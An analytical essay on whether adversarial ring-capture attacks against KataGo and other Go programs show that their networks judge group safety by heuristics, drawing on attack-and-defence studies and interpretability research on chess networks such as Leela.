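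The most recent published systematic test appears to be of the May 2024 network. The KataGo project had already released the first of a series of larger, stronger networks that month, but Tseng and colleagues didn't test it because they would have had to adapt their software.

KataGo's developers were still training it to fix blind spots through 2025, according to *Extra Networks*, KataGo's page of specially trained versions. The page warns that one very small network, posted in April 2025, may be especially weak at handling very large groups and capturing races, "more than neural nets in Go already are". The developers evidently still regarded these situations as a general weakness at that time.

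KataGo's public totals imply that volunteers added about 1.3 billion rows of data to the main training run between the start of ring training and the May 2024 network, and about 1.5 billion rows since then. If the share of games starting from rings stayed the same, the newest networks could have had more than twice as much ring training as the May 2024 network. The run's update log describes two new models from March and April 2026 as very strong, but reports no tests on rings.

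The release notes are no more informative about rings. KataGo's *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS* (2026) and the notes for the preceding versions mainly describe new features and bug fixes. An optional feature for analysing games was added in October 2025. If the user steps through a variation until KataGo finds a move it had overlooked, KataGo can take that move into account when the user steps back to an earlier position. This could help if the user already suspects that a ring can be captured, but it doesn't improve the network's first judgment.

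After KataGo released its transformer networks in July 2026, the analysis service AI Sensei adopted the strongest of them. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here* promises "fewer misreads in complicated fights", but it gives no figures and doesn't mention rings. The new networks may well be better at judging rings, but greater strength and a different design didn't protect earlier programs.

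## Whether the failures show that the networks play by heuristics

Researchers trained new adversaries against several repaired KataGo networks, and each of those networks still lost large rings. Some people infer that KataGo judges all groups by heuristics, including the ordinary ones it nearly always gets right. Set out in full, the argument has four premises:

1. In ordinary games, KataGo judges whether groups are safe better than any human.
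2. With ring-shaped groups, it makes mistakes that beginners avoid, and these mistakes depend on a closed loop, which doesn't affect whether the group is safe.
3. A system with a general concept of group safety wouldn't make such mistakes.
4. Neither a feasible amount of search nor training on examples removes the mistakes.

Therefore, KataGo's judgments of ordinary groups rest on heuristics too.

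The argument depends mainly on the second and third premises. If both are true, KataGo has no general concept of group safety, however well it plays. The first premise rules out the explanation that KataGo is simply bad at Go, and the fourth rules out mistakes that a little more search or training would fix.

The premises still establish only that the network makes mistakes about rings, so the conclusion extends to ordinary groups only if the network judges both in the same way. This is plausible, because the same layers evaluate every position. David Wu's double-counting hypothesis also implies it, since the method he describes gives right answers on ordinary groups and wrong ones on rings. But a network could also use several methods and rely on a poor one only for shapes that were rare in its training.

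### Who holds this view

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and a co-author of Wang and colleagues' paper, made a similar argument in February 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported Kellin Pelrine's wins. He told the newspaper that people had been "far too hasty" in crediting machines with superhuman intelligence. According to the article, he also thought that deep-learning systems understand only the specific situations they have been exposed to, and can't generalise in ways that people find easy.

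The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *David beats Go-liath*, quoted Russell and argued that deep learning doesn't entail conceptual depth. Taken literally, a single network that plays superbly without deep concepts would prove this claim, even if other networks had such concepts. Russell's reported view is much stronger because it covers deep-learning systems in general.

Tseng and colleagues make the narrower claim that the best Go programs fail to represent cyclic shapes, which amateurs learn easily, even after training on many examples in which these shapes decide the game. The claim doesn't cover how the programs judge ordinary groups.

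Even the narrower claim needs some care, because loops may distort the network's judgment of safety even if it can represent them. Beginners can save a ring-shaped group without noticing its shape, because they only have to check whether the group can live. In the matched positions, KataGo's evaluation changes when a ring closes, so the loop does affect the network's output.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* grew out of its author's interest in how networks learn concepts. Go has few basic concepts, including liberties, living groups and dead groups. The author had been certain that AlphaGo and its successors would learn these robustly, but concluded that they had learned something similar that worked only well enough for training. The post counts this as evidence against the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different learners tend to learn the same concepts when they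 study the same things.

### Whether these programs are superhuman

KataGo's results in ordinary games strongly support the first premise. 천 (2026) reported in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승* that Shin Jin-seo's win in July 2026 was the first by a professional against KataGo in an official game, and he received a two-stone handicap. 羊城晚报 comments that when a Go program leaves an unsettled group alone, it almost certainly has an answer ready. In a cyclic attack, KataGo leaves its ring alone even though it has no answer.

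*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* argues that people should stop describing Go as a game in which AI has clearly overtaken humans, because a strong amateur could beat the best programs.

A commenter objected that the amateur had copied the winning strategy from a program that found it. That program was trained much like KataGo, using an estimated 7% to 14% of KataGo's training compute. The author replied that chess players also prepare with computers. Someone who beat Magnus Carlsen, then the top-rated player, with a line found by a computer would still have beaten him, because the score doesn't depend on where the knowledge came from. The commenter answered that if someone had found the line by querying a simulation of Carlsen millions of times, it would be unclear who had beaten him.

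The commenter also suspected that only KataGo had the problem. Tony Wang, replying for the research team, pointed to the adversary's wins against Leela Zero and ELF, and to a video in which two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudge ring positions. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

Both sides could accept the first premise, because it concerns only ordinary games, where KataGo plays far better than people. They disagree about whether "superhuman" should describe how a program usually performs or how it performs against an opponent who has studied its weaknesses.

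A more serious problem is that KataGo's rating measures the whole program, including its search, while the argument's conclusion is about the network. Without search, the 2022 network plays like a weak professional. Ratings also summarise whole games, so a program could be rated above professionals because of better openings and more efficient endgames, while judging the safety of groups no better than they do.

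The argument holds even with a weaker premise. A network at the level of a weak professional still judges ordinary groups far better than someone who learned the game a few months ago, so its mistakes about rings are surprising.

### How people would fare against such an attacker

According to the second premise, KataGo's mistakes depend on an irrelevant feature, and beginners avoid those mistakes. The matched positions support the first claim without any comparison with people, because the rules of Go determine which side is winning. The claim about beginners requires comparing them with KataGo, and the conditions for that comparison were unequal.

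The cyclic adversary played about a million games against a series of KataGo networks, starting with weak ones. A person who played ten games a day for 30 years would play about 110,000. Each network was frozen, so it couldn't learn from its losses, whereas a person who kept losing the same way would start to play differently. No human has faced an opponent that practised in this way against frozen copies of them. If someone could make such a copy of a professional, the training might uncover positions in which the professional regularly misses something a beginner would see.

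Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tried something similar on a small scale in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*. They trained a neural network to imitate people's choices in simple tasks, trained an adversary against that network, and then tested the adversary on real people. In one task, people repeatedly chose between two options while the adversary controlled which choices would earn a reward. It had to assign the same number of rewards to both options, but it still steered people to its target option about 70% of the time.

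So training against a frozen copy can find weaknesses in people too. However, the people in this task could not work out which option would be rewarded next, whereas a Go player can see everything that matters in a position and can examine a group they are unsure about.

People also make stable errors that no attacker had to discover. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because one has arrowheads pointing outwards and the other has them pointing inwards. The arrowheads don't change the lines' length, and the illusion persists even for people who know about it. This doesn't show that people lack a concept of length, and a stable error about rings likewise wouldn't prove that KataGo lacks a concept of safety.

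Some irrelevant features even mislead people and networks in the same direction. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (2023), Veerabadran and colleagues showed people pairs of pictures with tiny changes designed to fool image classifiers. When asked which picture looked more like a cat, for example, people picked the one altered to make the classifier label it a cat more often than chance. But the effect on people was slight, while similar changes can reverse a classifier's answer.

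The comparison with illusions is weakest when it comes to correcting the error. Someone who distrusts their eyes can check any line with a ruler, and a Go player can check a group of any shape by counting liberties and looking for two eyes. KataGo's equivalent is its search, which applies the rules exactly. But the network that misjudges the ring also guides the search, so its error can steer the search away from the moves that would expose it.

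This suggests that beginners may be better at checking than at judging by eye. The network evaluates a position in a single pass, which is more like a person's first glance at the board than careful reading. Beginners who saw a ring for half a second might misjudge it too. So the second premise is true of KataGo as a program, but it doesn't show that the network's single-pass evaluation of a ring is worse than a beginner's first glance.

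### Whether one faulty step could explain the mistakes

If a general concept has to be right about every unfamiliar case, the third premise is true by definition, and KataGo's mistakes about rings show that it lacks such a concept. But failing such a strict test doesn't mean that KataGo uses heuristics, because a method can compute the right quantity exactly over a wide range of cases and still go wrong outside that range.

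The liberty count in Wu's double-counting hypothesis is such a method. It fails on large loops but gives the exact count for any group without one, whatever its size or shape, if the network has enough layers to carry the counts from end to end. It would therefore work on countless groups that never appeared in training, so it would be odd to call it a rule of thumb fitted to familiar shapes.

The same thing happens in belief propagation, an algorithm Judea Pearl introduced in the 1980s for combining uncertain evidence. The algorithm gives exact probabilities when the links between the variables form a tree. When the links form loops, it can count the same evidence repeatedly and give probabilities too close to 0 or 1. It still follows the laws of probability at each step, but it is exact only over a limited range.

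One faulty step of this kind doesn't seem to explain every failure, because KataGo is not always reliable on large groups without loops either. Before the adversary specialised in rings, it beat KataGo's network, when the network played without search, by capturing very large groups, most of which weren't rings. The later gift attack depended on a repetition rule and involved no ring. Repairing a single faulty step should also have fixed every kind of ring at once, but the retrained networks handled some kinds and kept losing others. This is weaker evidence, because training may have left the faulty method in place and added corrections for particular shapes.

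The number of successful attacks is a poor measure of how much the network fails to understand. All nine adversaries from the rounds of attack and defence exploited rings, and one faulty step could have made all nine attacks possible. The gift attack has much less in common with these attacks, so it adds more to the case for heuristics than an attack using another kind of ring would.

Suppose that a network with a mostly general method has a one-in-five chance of containing a flaw like the one about rings, and that a network of heuristics is certain to contain one. Finding the flaw then multiplies the odds in favour of heuristics by five. Finding an unrelated flaw with the same probabilities would multiply them by five again, while finding a flaw involving a second kind of ring would barely change them. These probabilities are invented, but with any reasonable choice the third premise becomes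 the claim that such mistakes are more likely if the network uses heuristics and still possible if it doesn't.

### What the failed repairs can prove

The results on search add less to the argument than the fourth premise suggests. The network guides the search, so a search that misses the capture of a ring mostly repeats the network's own mistake. This failure does show that the mistake persists through many of the positions leading up to the capture. The results on training are better evidence about the concept itself.

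One explanation for those results is that the networks had too few examples and too little compute. In early 2023, two months after ring positions entered KataGo's training, Wu wrote in the discussion of *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* that the predictions were still improving with each new network, though some kinds of ring seemed harder to learn. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, Tseng and colleagues trained the KataGo networks with only 1.3% of the estimated compute used to train the original. With so little extra training, an already trained network may add corrections to its existing method instead of replacing it.

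The examples were a small share of the training data, but there were many of them. KataGo's volunteers added about 1.3 billion rows of data, each recording one position, between the start of ring training and the May 2024 network. If between 0.08% and 0.3% of those rows came from games that started with rings, the network had roughly one to four million such positions. Many would resemble one another, because each game supplies several, but they would still far outnumber the handful of examples that a beginner needs along with an explanation.

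That comparison is also flawed because the beginner gets the explanation in words, from someone who already has the concept. KataGo's network has to learn what a lost ring has in common with an ordinary dead group from data such as search results and final scores. A person who had to learn this way might need far more examples too.

The retraining results are better evidence about what the 2022 network knew than about what networks can learn. If that network had understood group safety and merely misapplied it to loops, a small correction should have been enough. Its slow, uneven progress suggests that it had no such understanding. More training, or different training, might still produce it. Tseng and colleagues think that robust Go programs may be possible, probably with significant changes in design. They say that defences that generalise efficiently and sufficiently varied training are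 still missing.

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* described two possibilities before most of these results existed. KataGo might almost have the right concepts, with one or two bugs that further training could remove. Or it might misjudge so many kinds of position that a new adversary would always find another. For rings, the results up to May 2024 support the second possibility. They don't show that KataGo has a similar number of hidden mistakes in how it judges ordinary groups.

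### What researchers have found inside chess networks

Adversaries are good at finding failures, but they reveal little about how a network gets other positions right. Researchers have studied that question most closely in chess networks trained in much the same way as KataGo.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues looked for human concepts inside AlphaZero, which had learned chess entirely from games against itself. They took many concepts, including material, mobility, king safety and threats, from the evaluation function of Stockfish, a chess program with hand-written rules. For each concept, they trained a linear probe, a simple formula for estimating the concept's value from the network's activations. They repeated this for every block of layers and for many stages of training.

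Probes recovered many of the concepts accurately from the trained network, but much less accurately from the network before training. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world chess champion and a co-author of the paper, compared games by versions of the network from different stages of training. He judged that the network learned the value of the pieces first, mainly between steps 16,000 and 32,000 of a million-step run. Its understanding of king safety improved after that.

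This shows that self-play can produce internal representations that match human concepts, at least in normal positions. It doesn't show that the representations are general, because McGrath and colleagues tested their probes on positions from ordinary chess, where a good heuristic for king safety would give nearly the same values as a general concept. A probe also can't show whether the network uses the information that the probe detects.

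In a Go network, the output that predicts who will own each point works much like a probe for group safety, and it is trained with the rest of the network. In Ju and colleagues' convolutional network, this output did much worse on games with cyclic attacks than a prediction that favoured neither player at any point would have done. So a concept that researchers can read from a network in ordinary games may be badly wrong in unusual ones.

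Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) went further in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, which Russell also co-wrote. They studied Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, and ran only its policy network, a transformer, without any search. They wanted to know whether the network considers future moves or just recognises good ones from the look of the position. They chose about 22,500 puzzles that Leela solved and a weaker network didn't, and tested the network in three ways:

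- They ran it on a puzzle and on a slightly altered version with a different solution, then copied activations for one square at a time from the second run into the first. Leela's choice of move was unusually sensitive to the square where its own next move but one would land.
- They found an attention head, a component that carries information between squares, that linked this future square to the square of the immediate move. Switching off the link damaged the network's play much more than switching off others.
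- They trained a probe to predict the player's following move, after the opponent's reply. It was right 92% of the time in positions where Leela saw a single best line.

The first two tests are more informative than ordinary probing because they change the activations and measure the effect on the move. They show that the network uses information about a future move to choose the present one. A rule that responded only to the appearance of the current position would probably not depend on the square of that future move.

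Cruz (2025) extended this work in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*. He found signs that Leela's network processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead and along more than one line of play. The depth of this look-ahead varied widely between positions.

In another follow-up, *Iterative Inference in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) found a failure closer to KataGo's. They converted the activations at each layer of Leela's network into a choice of move, as if that layer were the last. Playing strength rose steadily through the layers. In some puzzles, however, the middle layers produced the correct move and later layers replaced it with a wrong one. The last layers tended to rank safe moves above aggressive ones. Sandmann and colleagues suggest that heuristics in the later layers can override a correct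 calculation.

So a network can contain both look-ahead and heuristics, and the heuristics can override the look-ahead. KataGo may work the same way, but these studies can't show that it does. Leela's transformer sends information directly between distant squares, while the attacked KataGo networks mostly pass it from one point to the next. Jenner and colleagues also selected puzzles that Leela solved, so their results are better evidence of how Leela succeeds than of how often it relies on look-ahead.

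### How far the conclusion reaches

The argument's premises could support three conclusions, and the evidence for them differs greatly.

The most limited claim is that the tested networks judge large rings by heuristics. The evidence supports this, though more strongly for the retrained networks than for the original 2022 network, which might have had an exact counting method that failed on loops. After retraining, whether a network saved its ring could depend on the size of the ring or the shape of the stones inside it, even when a person would find the defence equally easy. A collection of corrections fitted to particular shapes explains this pattern more easily than a single faulty step does.

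To establish the stronger conclusion that these networks consist mostly of heuristics, researchers would need to know how much of the networks' ordinary play depends on heuristics. An adversary's win rate doesn't measure this, because the adversary steers every game towards the same weakness. Ladders and the gift attack show that the weaknesses extend beyond rings. But the evidence of look-ahead in Leela makes it unsafe to assume that everything else in a game-playing network is a heuristic.

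With suitable training data, transformers in experiments by Ye and colleagues learned an exact method for finding connected points. This refutes the strongest conclusion, that deep learning produces only heuristics. The attacks on Go programs couldn't have established that conclusion anyway, because they tested a few designs on one game. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether the cause of the failures is self-play of the kind AlphaZero used or deep learning more generally.

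The KataGo networks and the vision transformer in these experiments date from 2022 to 2024. They learned only to play Go, and nobody could explain a mistake to them in words. Their failures don't establish a limit on what current AI systems can do. For example, a system that can write and run a flood fill can count the liberties of any ring exactly, even if its network would miscount them without running the code.
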